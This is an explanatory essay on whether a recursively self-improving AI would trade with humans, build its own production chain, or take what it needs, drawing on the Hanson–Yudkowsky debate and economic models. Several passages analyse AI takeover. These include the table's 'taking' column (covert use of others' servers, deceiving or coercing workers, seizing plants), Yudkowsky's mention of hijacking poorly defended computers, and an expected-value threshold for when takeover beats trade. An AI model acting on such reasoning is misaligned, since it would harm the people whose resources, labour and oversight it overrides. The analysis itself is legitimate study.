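# Would a Recursively Self-Improving AI Trade with Humans or Build Its Own Production Pipeline?

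## What the question is, and what an AI would need to buy or make

In recursive self-improvement, AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the next round of research. This research is software work, but the software runs on chips in buildings that draw power from a grid, and people currently build and repair nearly all of this equipment. Whoever wants the process to continue must buy the equipment and power from people, produce them, or take them without the owner's consent. Economists, forecasters and AI-safety researchers disagree about which of these a very capable AI would do. The answer affects how fast such an AI could improve, since a buyer has to wait for its suppliers, and how much control people would keep, since suppliers can refuse to sell.

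The term "recursive self-improvement" covers very different degrees of automation. Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself*, reserves it for an AI that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and says the company has not reached that point. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, but in that article the term means AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug the next model.

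In late 2026 AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and runs many of the experiments, while people still choose the problems and judge the results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Google reported no significant end-to-end acceleration of its own research (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026).

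### What the process consumes

The most obvious input is compute, the chips and running time used to train and run AI. Compute needs electricity. Chips and power stations require materials and machines, and Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter edited by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, describes part of that supply chain: specialised mines supply high-purity quartz, factories turn the quartz into silicon wafers, lithography machines etch the wafers into chips, and someone has to put up giant buildings to house the chips. All of this takes physical labour, for maintenance as well as construction, because cooling systems and power lines wear out whether or not the AI is growing. The research also draws on human expertise and data, such as an engineer's knowledge of why a factory's output has dropped, or records of how patients responded to a drug. It also needs ideas about AI and every part of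 its supply chain.

| Input | Buying | Making | Taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Order chips, or rent time in a data centre | Design chips and run the factories that produce them | Run on other people's servers without permission |
| Electricity | Sign a contract with a utility | Build power stations and lines | Divert power, or seize a plant |
| Materials and machines | Order wafers, chemicals, lithography machines | Mine, refine and build machine tools | Seize stocks, mines or factories |
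| Physical labour | Hire workers or contractors | Build robots and operate them | Deceive or coerce people into doing the work |
| Human expertise and data | Pay specialists, license records | Run experiments and generate training data | Copy private records and documents |
| Ideas | License patents, commission research | Do the research | Steal trade secrets |

The rows depend on one another. An AI that makes its own chips still has to buy lithography machines, and if it makes those too, it has to buy lenses and lasers. A producer can "make" compute in the ordinary sense and still have thousands of suppliers. Ideas are different because a published paper costs the reader nothing. An AI can learn from one without buying or stealing anything, though it still relies on people to keep publishing.

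An AI that took what it needed would often still depend on people, because a stolen power station still needs its operators. Planned Obsolescence raises the possibility that AI systems might get their infrastructure by manipulating or coercing people, perhaps in secret, and that they might take over the world while still relying on humans for key physical tasks. In such a world, the AI would have power over its workers but could not replace them.

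### The economics of making and buying

Manufacturers constantly face make-or-buy decisions, in which they choose whether to produce an input themselves or purchase it. The choice depends on opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative a producer gives up when it uses a resource. A producer may therefore be better off buying something it could make well. For example, if a robot spends an hour laying cable, the opportunity cost may be the servers it could have assembled in that time.

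A producer has a comparative advantage in a good when it gives up less of other goods to make it than other producers do, even if it is worse at making everything. Suppose an AI's robots can assemble five server racks or lay ten metres of cable in an hour, and a human crew can assemble one rack or lay four metres. The robots are better at both jobs, but they give up half a rack for each metre of cable they lay, while the crew gives up only a quarter of a rack. The crew therefore has the comparative advantage in cable. If the robots move one hour from cable to racks, they assemble five more racks and lay ten fewer metres of cable. If the crew moves two and a half hours from racks to cable, it lays ten more metres and assembles two and a half fewer racks. The total length of cable stays the same, and there are two and a half extra racks to share.

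That calculation leaves out transaction costs, meaning what it takes to find, instruct, check and trust a trading partner. Two and a half racks take the robots half an hour. If they would spend longer than that explaining the job and inspecting the cable, they are better off laying it themselves. A producer for which this is true of every input ends up in autarky, producing everything it needs without trade. An AI in that position would run its own production pipeline, a chain of mines, factories, power plants, robots and research that uses no inputs bought from humans.

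*Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* states that an AI can pull ahead of everyone else by working alone only if self-improvement is the fastest route to better AI. A self-improving AI does gain a compounding advantage, because each gain in intelligence makes the next one easier. But if a rival AI that trades with the rest of the economy improves faster still, progress in AI stays tied to progress in the economy. The relevant comparison is therefore between an AI working alone and an equally capable AI with suppliers. Comparing an AI with a human company tends to make independence look better than it is.

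### Three loops with different needs

How much an AI has to buy depends heavily on what it is improving. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought distinguish feedback loops in software, where AI writes better AI software for existing chips; in chip technology, where it designs better chips; and in chip production, where it produces more chips, which in the long run means expanding the whole industrial base behind them.

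The software loop seems to need the least. An AI can distil itself into a smaller model or make its code more efficient, and then run more copies on the same hardware. In principle, a single data centre would be enough, provided its electricity bill is paid and its broken parts are replaced. The AI would then hardly need to choose between trading and building for most of the items in the table above, at least until the software improvements run out, as Planned Obsolescence predicts they eventually will.

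Software research still needs chips, because researchers have to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and experiment compute matter equally. The rate at which researchers find better algorithms is then proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of compute. With compute fixed, doubling that rate takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Overall progress also comes from growth in training compute, so doubling the overall rate of progress through software alone requires algorithms to improve some two to three times as fast, which takes roughly four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises the figure to perhaps ten, because a lab that has been moving fast for months has already used the easy ideas.

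Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a similar formula, in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Under this formula, ten times the labour yields about 3.5 times the progress on the same chips, and ten times the progress if the lab also has ten times the chips. Getting ten times the progress from labour alone would take about 66 times the labour. A lab whose AI has made its researchers far more productive therefore has a strong reason to get more chips. Tadepalli argues that, after accounting for the contribution of compute, AI explains less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration, against METR's guess of about 80%. Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. On either figure, though, more chips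 speed up the software loop, so an AI that refused to acquire any would improve more slowly.

The chip-design loop calls for a different mix of buying and making. An AI could design a chip using only compute and engineering software, but manufacturing it takes a factory. The AI can pay another firm to do that, as Nvidia does. It then produces the designs itself and buys nearly everything physical, and each round of improvement has to wait for the manufacturer to deliver. If the AI built its own factory, an outside manufacturer could no longer refuse to make its chips, but the AI would have to take on one of the most intricate production processes there is.

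The industrial loop requires every input in the table. More chips require more factories, which require more machines, materials, power and labor, so AI and robots would have to expand all of these together or find someone else to do it. If they did it without any human help, they would be what Cotra calls self-sufficient AI. The choice between trade and self-sufficiency is sharpest in this loop, because existing industry already holds almost all the mines and machine tools, and an AI that bought from it would avoid the time needed to replace them. Anthropic says that fully recursive improvement of AI would not by itself immediately change how industrial production occurs. An AI could therefore improve its software a great deal while factories still ran as before.

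Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill use the same classification to argue that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would by default concentrate power in one company or country, while one that involved the full chain of chip production would spread across many countries and industries. Their argument depends on who owns the inputs at the start, so it would hold less well if the software loop first produced an AI able to build or seize the rest of the chain.

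### A company and an AI as deciders

Discussions of whether "an AI" would trade often fail to distinguish between two decision-makers. One is a company that runs the self-improvement process for profit. Anthropic or Google, not the models that write its code, decides whether to order chips or design them. Even an AI agent that negotiated the contracts would be spending the company's money for the company's purposes. For the company, whether to make or buy is an ordinary business question about price, delivery time and the risk of relying on one supplier.

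Company decisions alone could nevertheless lead to production without people, even if no AI wanted independence. Planned Obsolescence predicts that once AI can handle every part of its own production, AI companies, chip factories and the makers of factory equipment will race to automate, because automation is faster and cheaper. If a supplier is slow to automate, an AI company can take over that stage itself. The firms might keep buying from one another throughout, with fewer and fewer human workers and eventually none.

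The other decider is an AI that pursues goals of its own, whether or not its developer intended it to have them. It would weigh things that do not appear in a company's accounts, such as the chance that a supplier reports it or that its operators shut it down. Before buying anything, it would also have to decide whether to improve itself at all. In *AI will not want to self improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2026) argues that most AIs capable of self-improvement would have very good reasons not to attempt it. An improved AI threatens the original just as smarter-than-human AI threatens humans, because it may have different aims and the ability to get its way.

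Salib's argument is weaker if the AI can ensure that its successor shares its goals, because it then has much less to fear. The argument also has little bearing on the company, which may order the next round of improvement for profit even if the current model would have declined. An AI that did decline would still need electricity and replacement parts to keep running, so it would still have to choose between buying, making and taking, but on a smaller scale.

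### Where the dispute began

In *Dreams of Autarky* (1999), the economist Robin Hanson argued that futurists habitually expect future technologies to depend far less on the wider economy than they probably will. One of his examples was the "local singularity", in which a small group's technology improves so quickly that the group can take over everything. Later writers speak of a "local takeoff", meaning very fast AI progress concentrated in one system or project. In late 2008, Hanson debated the idea on the blog *Overcoming Bias* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI-safety researcher who thought such a takeoff likely. According to LessWrong, a forum where much of the later discussion took place, the two held a live debate at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, and Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the exchange as a book in 2013.

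## Arguments from specialisation: why a self-improving AI might trade, and why it might not

Hanson's objection to the local singularity rests on economic history. For most of history, a tribe of a few dozen people produced nearly everything it used. Later, towns divided the work among trades, whole regions specialised, and factories came to assemble parts made on one continent from materials from another. Hanson argues that the benefits of specialisation vastly outweigh the cost of all this shipping. Some of the benefit is extra output, as with the cable and the server racks. The rest is faster innovation, because specialists who work near one another are far better at improving their speciality.

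A system that cut itself off would give up both. When the world's regions had little contact, the smaller ones grew more slowly. Hanson's modern example is chip design, which keeps getting harder but still advances because a richer world can spend more on it. An isolated group would face the same rising difficulty with only its own budget. It could overtake everyone else only if progress in its field depended on nothing outside that field and the field was powerful enough by itself to win control of the world. Hanson wrote that the world had not yet seen such a technology.

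Hanson doubts that anyone would choose autarky, though he does not claim it is physically impossible. Small isolated systems become more capable over time, he argues, but so do connected ones, which start far ahead. An AI's ability to build a chip factory is therefore poor evidence that it would build one.

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), the book of Hanson and Yudkowsky's 2008 debate, describes a historical test of this view. In the 1960s the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart led a team that used computers to build better tools, and planned to use those tools to build even better ones. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson considers the project the closest anyone had come to a closed loop of self-improving tools, but it did not lead to a takeover. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's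 explanation is that a useful tool takes thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate from a large community of builders and users.

Engelbart's failure is weaker evidence about AI than about software teams, because his tools helped people do research but could not do it for them. An AI that can run a hundred thousand copies of itself would have something like its own community, and it could divide work among the copies as a large firm does among departments, without trading with anyone. However, copies of one model share blind spots, and they would start without mines or chip factories.

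### Owning the supply chain

Yudkowsky had a different explanation for why no computing group ever got far ahead of the rest of the world. A group like Engelbart's had to buy processors from a company like Intel and electricity from a utility. However much the group improved its software, it could not make the next processor cheaper or the power station more efficient, because other people ran those stages of production. Yudkowsky argued that gains compound only through the stages a group controls, so a group that does more of the work itself is more likely to get far ahead.

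As a hypothetical example, suppose an AI owns the stages that account for a fifth of the cost of its compute, and it finds a way to halve the cost of any stage it owns. Its compute becomes 10% cheaper. If it owned every stage, its compute would become 50% cheaper, and it could run twice as many copies to search for the next improvement.

If the suppliers also innovate, and cut the cost of the other four-fifths by 20% in the same period, an AI that buys from them gets compute that is 26% cheaper in total. An AI that owned everything would still do better, saving 50%, if it could improve glass-making, mining and power transmission as easily as its own speciality. If its methods worked only in the fifth it already understood, it would save just 10%, because it would not benefit from the suppliers' improvements. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree partly about which of these AIs to expect.

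Yudkowsky's example was molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build objects atom by atom. A factory of this kind that could make solar cells and copies of itself would hardly need an outside economy. He imagined a hundred groups working on such machines, with one succeeding a week before the others. Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, had calculated that some kinds of self-copying machine could spread over the Earth in two days, so a week's lead might seem enough to win.

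Yudkowsky then gave reasons to doubt that conclusion. A machine can make 25%, 90% or 99% of its own parts and still need an expensive chip from somebody else, so several countries would probably approach full self-copying together. Factories also need designs, and although people have complete control over every bit in a computer, it still takes millions of programmers around the world to make computers do what anyone wants.

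That last difficulty protects people less when the designer is an AI. In the most extreme version of the example, human minds run as software at ten thousand times normal speed, in an economy that already has atom-by-atom factories. They can do almost a year of research in fifty minutes, and the factories can build each new design immediately. Yudkowsky used this example to argue that a very short lead can become a large one once the same party controls both research and production. He did not offer it as a forecast.

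Hanson replied that automation and local production are separate matters. Every factory in the world could run without workers and still specialise, each one sending its product to the next. Yudkowsky answered that moving data between computers costs almost nothing, yet a typical computer does its hard calculations on its own processors instead of sending them to distant specialised ones. That was a fair description in 2008, but today a phone sends its user's question to a data centre full of specialised chips that no phone could hold. In this case, cheap data transport has led to specialisation, which supports Hanson's view.

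An AI can also benefit from improving stages of the supply chain it doesn't own. If it discovers a better way to etch silicon, it can license the method to its chip supplier in exchange for cheaper chips. But the supplier then knows the method and may sell the same chips to a rival.

### Doing one job and buying the rest

In the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* (2009), the nanotechnology writer J. Storrs Hall reaches Hanson's conclusion by asking how a single AI should spend its time. The AI needs capital, power and space like any other enterprise, so it can put at most its profit into improving itself. Hall assumes this profit is 10% of its income, which would be about a thousand times the share of effort that human society was devoting to AI.

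A single human-level AI would still gain very little from working on itself. Hall estimates that about 30,000 people worked on AI and related sciences, and assumes that together they improved the field at the rate of Moore's Law, the trend by which chips double in power every couple of years or less. One researcher's share of that progress is about 0.002 per cent a year, and the AI would improve itself by roughly as little. If it instead took a job as an accountant and spent its wages on new hardware, it would benefit each year from everyone else's progress.

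Hall argues that the level of ability at which an AI would do better to stop trading keeps rising. When human-level AI is cheap, chip-makers can use it too, so Intel's designers improve along with the AI that would replace them. On Hall's assumptions, an AI that works alone falls further and further behind the market, even if it spends all its effort on improving itself. Even if the field needs only 300 researchers to keep up its pace, one researcher's share of the improvement is 0.2% a year, compared with roughly 60% for Moore's Law.

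The calculation depends on the AI being one worker among thousands. Hall also considers 30,000 AIs that replace the entire field, and finds that their research capacity could more than triple every year, reaching the equivalent of about five billion people after a decade. Hall treats these AIs as a community. But if one company owned all 30,000, it would have as much research capacity as the rest of the world had before, and it would gain little by buying software from others, though it would still have to get its hardware somewhere.

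Some of Hall's premises have aged badly. He argued that if AI were especially good at programming, programmers would already have tools that made them drastically more productive, which they did not in 2009. Now AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Hall also noted that an AI running on laboratory equipment could spend all its time on research because someone else paid the bills, but he thought laboratories were too poor for this to matter. Today's AI laboratories have some of the largest computing budgets in the world. His point about the moving target has held up better, because chip designers and rival laboratories also use capable AI.

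### How much to trade

Ben Hoffman's *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* treats the choice between trading and working alone as a question of how much to do of each. If self-improvement alone is not an AI's fastest route, a mixture of self-improvement and trade may be. Hoffman's model assumes that an AI can get hardware only by buying it and software only by writing it itself.

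Let *S* be the quality of the software and *H* the amount of hardware. The AI's intelligence, *I*, rises with *S*^α × *H*^β, where α and β measure how much each input matters. The AI spends a share *A* of its effort on software and the rest on earning money for hardware, so the two inputs grow as follows:

- software: d*S*/d*t* = *b* × *A* × *I*
- hardware: d*H*/d*t* = *c* × (1 − *A*) × *I*

Here *b* is the software improvement that a unit of effort yields, and *c* is the hardware that a unit of paid work buys. A little more effort on software raises intelligence in proportion to α*b*/*S*, and a little more paid work raises it in proportion to β*c*/*H*. If one of these is larger, the AI should shift effort towards it until they are equal. To keep them equal it has to make software and hardware grow at the same percentage rate, which requires

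*A* = α / (α + β).

The AI spends half its time on paid work if hardware and software matter equally, and a third if software matters twice as much. The price of hardware doesn't affect this split. When hardware is cheap, an hour's wages buy more of it, but the AI already has so much that each extra unit adds less, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly. The split also stays the same if wages rise steadily or hardware keeps getting cheaper.

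An AI in this model trades constantly and may still outgrow its competitors, because no one else has access to its software. If α + β is greater than 1, its growth also accelerates without limit. Trade prevents a single winner only when the software is for sale. In that case anyone with enough money can assemble a leading AI, and the advantage of being first soon disappears.

If investors lend the AI money for hardware, it can work on its software full-time, at least while they expect a return. An AI company that spends its investors' money on chips is in a similar position. Its AI looks independent if you consider only the AI's own work, which is all research, but the company trades on an enormous scale on its behalf.

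### Earning a living

Hanson's argument raises a difficulty for the view that one AI will grow far ahead of the rest of the economy. Other producers sell most of what they make to pay for what they use, so why would a self-improving AI not need to do the same?

Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) offers a partial answer to whether a self-improving AI would trade with humans. He imagines that an AI whose progress is too slow might earn money from an application with practically unlimited demand. It could rent a huge amount of compute and use only half of it to pay the bills, leaving the other half for research.

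To see where the half comes from, suppose the AI rents 1,000 chips at $2 an hour each, and a chip doing paid work earns $4 an hour. The total rent is $2,000 an hour, which 500 chips can earn, leaving the other 500 for research. In general, the share of chips that must do paid work is the rent per chip divided by the earnings per working chip.

| Earnings per chip-hour, with rent at $2 | Share that must earn | Chips left for research, out of 1,000 |
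|---|---|---|
| $8.00 | 25% | 750 |
| $4.00 | 50% | 500 |
| $2.50 | 80% | 200 |
| $2.22 | 90% | 100 |
| $2.00 | 100% | 0 |

An AI that earns $4 on a chip it rents for $2 will attract imitators. If rivals offering the same service push earnings down to $2.50, 80% of the chips must work to cover the rent, leaving 200 for research instead of 500. Rivals would have the same effect if they bid the rent up to $3.20 while earnings stayed at $4. Hall's assumption of 10% reinvestment corresponds to earnings of about $2.22 at a $2 rent. Much of the disagreement between Hall and Yudkowsky is therefore about the AI's profit margin, which depends on how long it can do something valuable that its rivals can't.

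The argument also depends heavily on Yudkowsky's condition that demand is practically unlimited. If customers want only a fixed amount of the service, the price falls as the AI offers more, so it cannot keep renting chips at the same margin.

The free chips matter because the AI can reinvest what they produce. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, another of Yudkowsky's posts, a man buys a $10,000 bond and spends the $500 it pays each year, so his income from it never grows. If he reinvested the payments at the same rate, his holdings would double in about fourteen years. An AI that used all its compute to cover its rent would likewise have nothing to reinvest.

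How much the bills slow the AI down depends on how much extra compute speeds it up. *Hard Takeoff* describes an AI that would need fifty years on its current machines to make the changes it already has in mind, and suggests that 10,000 times the computing power might speed it up only tenfold, which would cut the wait to five years. Suppose the AI rents that much compute but has to use part of it for paid work. If the speed-up is the fourth root of the increase in compute, a smooth curve that fits Yudkowsky's figures, using half for paid work leaves a speed-up of about 8.4 and a wait of about six years. Using 80% leaves a speed-up of about 6.7 and a wait of about seven and a half years.

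With returns that diminish this steeply, losing most of its research compute delays the AI by only a year and a half. Competition would slow it more if research speed rose in direct proportion to compute, since going from 500 chips available for research to 200 would then make the research 60% slower. In either case, the AI can support itself and improve quickly, but it still has to rent from the data centre's owner.

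Yudkowsky also expected that more hardware could make the AI's self-improvement sustain itself. If each improvement leads to an average of 0.9 further improvements, the chain dies out after about ten in all, but at an average of 1.1 it keeps growing. More hardware could raise the average above one, because every improvement would apply to more computation and help the AI find the next one. Compute rented in an ordinary market could therefore start a process that ends the AI's dependence on ordinary markets. Yudkowsky mentions taking over poorly defended computers as another way to get compute.

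AI companies already face a version of this choice. They divide their chips between serving customers and doing research. If customers will pay less, the companies have less money for research unless investors make up the difference.

### Whether AIs can exchange what they know

A profit margin lasts only while rivals are unable to copy whatever earned it. In 2008 Yudkowsky thought copying would be hard. Two AIs might each form a concept of the same apple but store it in a form the other could not interpret, even if they ran identical source code. Copying would be much harder between AIs with different designs. He pointed out that a chess programmer could get a database of games but could not buy another program's understanding of them, so it was easier to let the new program learn from the raw data.

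He expected the same of improvements to an AI's code, apart from a few algorithms general enough for every AI to use. AIs sophisticated enough to adapt improvements from one design to another would already be able to do AI research, and by then the runaway process would have begun. If most improvements stay with the AI that makes them, the leader's advantage grows with each round of improvement.

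Accumulated knowledge gives the most advanced country an advantage, but Yudkowsky (2013) points out in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that knowledge also crosses borders, so other countries can catch up. China was growing at about 8% a year while Australia grew at 3%, because China could import ideas that others had already paid to develop. By contrast, the ancestors of humans left the ancestors of chimpanzees behind, because useful mutations in one line could not spread to the other. Which case AI resembles depends on how easily it can exchange knowledge.

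AI in 2025 and 2026 resembled the countries more than Yudkowsky expected. Several companies let anyone download their models' weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. A developer who downloads them gets everything another project's model has learned. Yudkowsky looked for such a product in 2008 and could not find one. A version of his barrier remains, since nobody can take the knowledge of chemistry from one model's weights and add it to a model of a different design.

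Developers get around that barrier by distillation, which means training one model on answers written by another. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it also used about 800,000 examples prepared with R1 to train smaller models designed by Alibaba and Meta. DeepSeek also trained one of the Alibaba models through its own trial and error instead, but the version that learned from R1 did considerably better.

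The second model receives data and does its own learning, as Yudkowsky described, but he seems to have underestimated how much skill a model can acquire from data written by a skilled model. Learning something from a good teacher takes far less effort than discovering it, even when teacher and student have nothing in common internally. Today's models also share a language, since they all learned from human text.

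Neither debater had foreseen this kind of AI. Yudkowsky based his view on the incompatible, hand-built programs of his time, while Hanson expected copies of human brains to come first. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says that Hanson's scenario has become less relevant because machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying. It adds that the researcher Paul Christiano took over the case for gradual change in 2018.

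Paid access allows a simpler kind of exchange, in which an AI sends a question to a competitor's model and pays for the answer without needing to know how that model works. The 2008 argument was about trading the contents of minds, and it gave little reason to doubt that minds could sell each other finished work.

Yudkowsky also rightly doubted that the future would contain many narrow AIs, each at human level in one field. He argued that an AI able to do biology research would need abilities that also let it learn other jobs, and wrote that an economy able to make toasters can generally make other things too. Each of the leading models now writes software, proves theorems and plans experiments. Such AIs have less reason than human professionals to trade skills with one another. They would trade mostly because they own different things, such as chips, factories, private data or a permit to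 build a power station.

### Selling a discovery or keeping it

Distillation copies a finished model's abilities, but not the training methods or records of failed experiments that would help a rival produce the next one. Laboratories keep much of this information to themselves. Several also hide their models' detailed reasoning, and their terms forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs. Laboratories' knowledge stays in-house mainly because they choose not to share it, so the important question is when an AI would make the same choice.

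Most discoveries are worth more to their owner if sold than if kept private. Yudkowsky compares them to Stephen King's novels. King could keep a book to himself, but he does much better by selling it to hundreds of thousands of people and buying other books with the money. If a discovery is like this, its owner sells it, the buyers catch up, and nobody gets far ahead.

His exception is a discovery that the owner can reinvest very quickly. In a deliberately absurd example, a simple trick produces superintelligence within five seconds. A rival might offer a billion dollars for the trick, but the owner would do better to keep it secret for five seconds and have everything. Selling it to a buyer with different goals would give that buyer the power to stop the owner from getting its way.

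An AI has more reason to sell a secret if the secret adds little to its growth or if rivals will soon discover it. Take a less extreme case, in which a secret lets an AI grow an extra 1% per day and rivals need thirty days to discover it themselves. By then the AI is about 35% ahead of where it would have been. If the secret adds only 1% per month, the lead is 1%, and a modest offer would be enough to buy the secret.

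In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky described an extreme case in which an AI could gain 10 units by sharing technology and trading, or 1,000 by taking over the universe. Hanson agreed that an AI that saw itself in a total war would fight rather than trade, but objected that almost any technology looks like a war to people who expect others to treat it as one. Companies in a peaceful economy let themselves depend on each other because they expect others to do the same. Anyone who predicts that AI will be different needs an argument about the technology itself.

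Yudkowsky distinguished three possible situations. Progress might be smooth enough that no one pulls ahead even if everyone keeps secrets. It might be steeper, so that a secretive leader would win but members of a group that shared its results would keep pace with each other. Or it might be so abrupt that a single discovery would let its owner take over, however much everyone had shared before. Hanson's warning about self-fulfilling expectations applies only to the second situation, where Yudkowsky placed nanotechnology. He thought AI belonged in the third.

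The debate did not settle this point, and the 1,000 units are an assumed value for a successful takeover that leaves out the chance of failure. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p* and otherwise gains the AI nothing, it beats trade only when *p* is above 1%. That threshold is low, but it rises in proportion to what the AI gets from trade. An AI that would get 500 units from trade would need a chance of success above 50%. An AI that expected its suppliers to help it achieve most of what it wanted would have little to gain by risking a takeover.

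By 2013 Yudkowsky had moved a little towards Hanson's view. He still expected a single project to pull ahead, mainly because he thought the returns on reinvested intelligence would be very large. But chess programs had improved faster once their developers published the code, and this, together with Hanson's arguments, persuaded him that an economy of many trading AIs was not completely unthinkable.

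A company can keep its method secret and sell what the method produces. The debate mostly passed over this option, which lies between publishing a discovery and hiding it. King's readers get the novel without learning how to write one, and an AI laboratory's customers get answers without the training recipe. While this works, an AI could trade on a large scale and still keep the advantage that Yudkowsky thought it would refuse to sell. Distillation makes this harder, because buyers can train their own models on the answers, and those models learn a little from each one.

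### Trade that leaves people out

Hanson's argument favours connected systems over isolated ones, but those connections need not include people. Yudkowsky granted, for the sake of argument, that AIs would trade with each other, but wrote that humans in an economy of fast-improving minds would be like a country that no one can invest in. AIs could install one another's improvements, whereas a human brain can't install new software, and its neurons fire at most a couple of hundred times a second.

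The 2013 paper compares investing in human minds to opening a shop in North Korea. Someone might slip past the border guards and sell goods there, but nobody would do it for profit when easier markets exist. Likewise, an AI that wanted to invest in other minds would get better returns from machines, so it would invest in people only if it cared about them for their own sake.

The comparison works for ideas about how to think better, but it is less convincing for electricity, land and copper. A utility can sell power to an AI whose thoughts its managers could never follow. People now own nearly all such resources, so even an AI with no use for human intelligence would at first have plenty to buy from them. How long this trade lasts depends on whether the AI can acquire or replace the property, and on whether human labour is still worth its wages once people no longer own the property.

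## Economic models of what human labour would be worth to a growing AI

Because of comparative advantage, even a very capable AI has a reason to hire people, but their pay may be low. Suppose that an hour of compute, with a robot attached if the job needs one, produces 100 units of chip design or 10 units of maintenance, while an hour of human work produces one unit of either. The AI gives up ten units of design for each unit of maintenance it produces, and a person gives up only one, so people have the comparative advantage in maintenance.

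The AI can get ten units of maintenance by using an hour of compute that would otherwise produce 100 units of design, or by hiring people for ten hours and paying them 50 units of design. Hiring people leaves it 50 units better off. The workers could have produced only ten units of design in that time, so they gain 40.

If compute costs $2 an hour, an hour of human maintenance saves the AI a tenth of that, or $0.20. The AI won't pay more, however badly it needs the maintenance, because it can do the job itself at that cost. A person who turns the job down can produce one unit of design, worth $0.02, so the wage will be between $0.02 and $0.20. Several AIs competing for workers would push the wage towards the top of that range, while a single AI with no rival employers could pay close to the bottom.

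The AI may also have to explain the job and check the result. If this takes a tenth of an hour of compute for every hour worked, the AI spends $0.20 to save $0.20, and gains nothing even if the person works for free. The general rule, with both amounts of compute measured per hour of human work, is:

highest wage = price of compute × (compute saved − compute spent on supervision)

An AI without robots cannot replace a broken pump, however much compute it has, so the most it would pay a technician is what the repair is worth. If the pump's failure shuts down 1,000 chips that each earn $2 an hour, the AI loses $2,000 an hour and would pay up to that much for a technician who could come an hour sooner. Technicians would normally earn far less because they compete with one another, but a shortage could make them very expensive.

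The value of human work to the AI therefore depends on which skills the AI improves. If it becomes twice as good at design and no better at maintenance, an hour of human maintenance saves it 20 units of design instead of 10. If it becomes twice as good only at maintenance, the hour saves 5 units, and if it becomes twice as good at both, the hour still saves 10. An AI that improved only its software and design skills would therefore find people's physical work more valuable, at least until its better designs included better robots.

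### Costs that can use up the gain

In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that AIs would gain by cutting "statue-slow, defenseless, noncontributing humans" out of their economy. "Noncontributing" seems too strong if comparative advantage holds, since people in the example do save the AI some compute, though that saving is only $0.20 an hour and could easily disappear.

Slow work is expensive when equipment has to wait. If a person takes an hour longer than a robot to repair a server with eight chips, the idle chips cost the AI $16, or eighty times the saving. If teaching someone the job takes ten hours of compute, which costs $20, the AI needs 100 hours of unpaid work to recover that money. Human error and sabotage are also a risk. If one hour of human work in 10,000 leads to $2,000 of damage, the expected loss is $0.20 an hour.

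Any of these could lead the AI in the example to hire nobody. They would matter little to an AI that had no robots and was losing $2,000 an hour because of a broken pump. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore much stronger for work an AI can do itself than for work it cannot.

Economists who expect trade to last point out that compute always has other uses. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* gives the example of a radiologist, whose job includes reading scans and making judgements that depend heavily on context. An AI might be able to make those judgements, but the same compute could diagnose thousands of other scans, so it makes sense to leave the judgements to the radiologist. This argument works as long as there are other scans to read. Once the AI has read them all, its compute has to move to less valuable work, so the compute that the radiologist frees up is worth less. Econlib also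 concedes that comparative advantage does not determine how the two sides divide the gains.

Horses are the usual counterexample, since engines replaced them almost completely. *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that people are different because AIs are imperfect substitutes for them, whereas engines were nearly perfect substitutes for horses. It adds that people can use new technology and equipment to become more productive, and that they own the AIs, so they will spend some of the profits on things other people make. The point about ownership is the most persuasive, because a customer who wants a human musician will pay for one even if a machine is cheaper. It is less reassuring if an AI controls its own earnings, because the AI may have no interest in human musicians.

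Even if trade continues, people may not earn enough from it to live on. Someone paid $0.20 an hour earns $1.60 in an eight-hour day. *On comparative advantage and AGI* asks how people who own no capital would survive if AI outcompeted their labour. The answer depends on what $1.60 would buy, and estimating that requires a model of the whole economy.

### Rising wages, then falling ones

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, starts from a standard growth model. An economy's output, *Y*, depends on its general technology *A*, labour *L*, ordinary computers *M* and all other capital *K*:

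*Y* = *A* × *L*^α × *K*^β × *M*^γ

The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. Because the inputs are multiplied together, ordinary computers complement human workers: an extra computer makes every worker more productive. Hanson then divides labour into human workers, *H*, and machines intelligent enough to do their jobs, *U*, so that *L* = *H* + *U*. Each intelligent machine therefore adds another worker to the total.

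At first nobody builds such machines, because they cost more than people do. A machine has to earn enough to cover the interest on its price and the value it loses as newer machines get cheaper. If computer prices halve every two years, a $100,000 machine initially loses value at a rate of about $35,000 a year. With 5% interest, it has to earn about $40,000 a year to be worth buying. Meanwhile, ordinary computers keep making people more productive, so wages rise with output per person.

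Eventually the rising wage meets the falling cost of a machine. From then on, competition keeps the two equal, and both halve every two years. If they met at $40,000, the wage would be $1,250 a year a decade later. Hanson notes that wages might fall below what a human needs to survive.

Growth speeds up enormously at the same point. Let *g* be the growth rate of general technology, *n* that of the human population, and *p* the rate at which computer prices fall. Output then grows at these rates:

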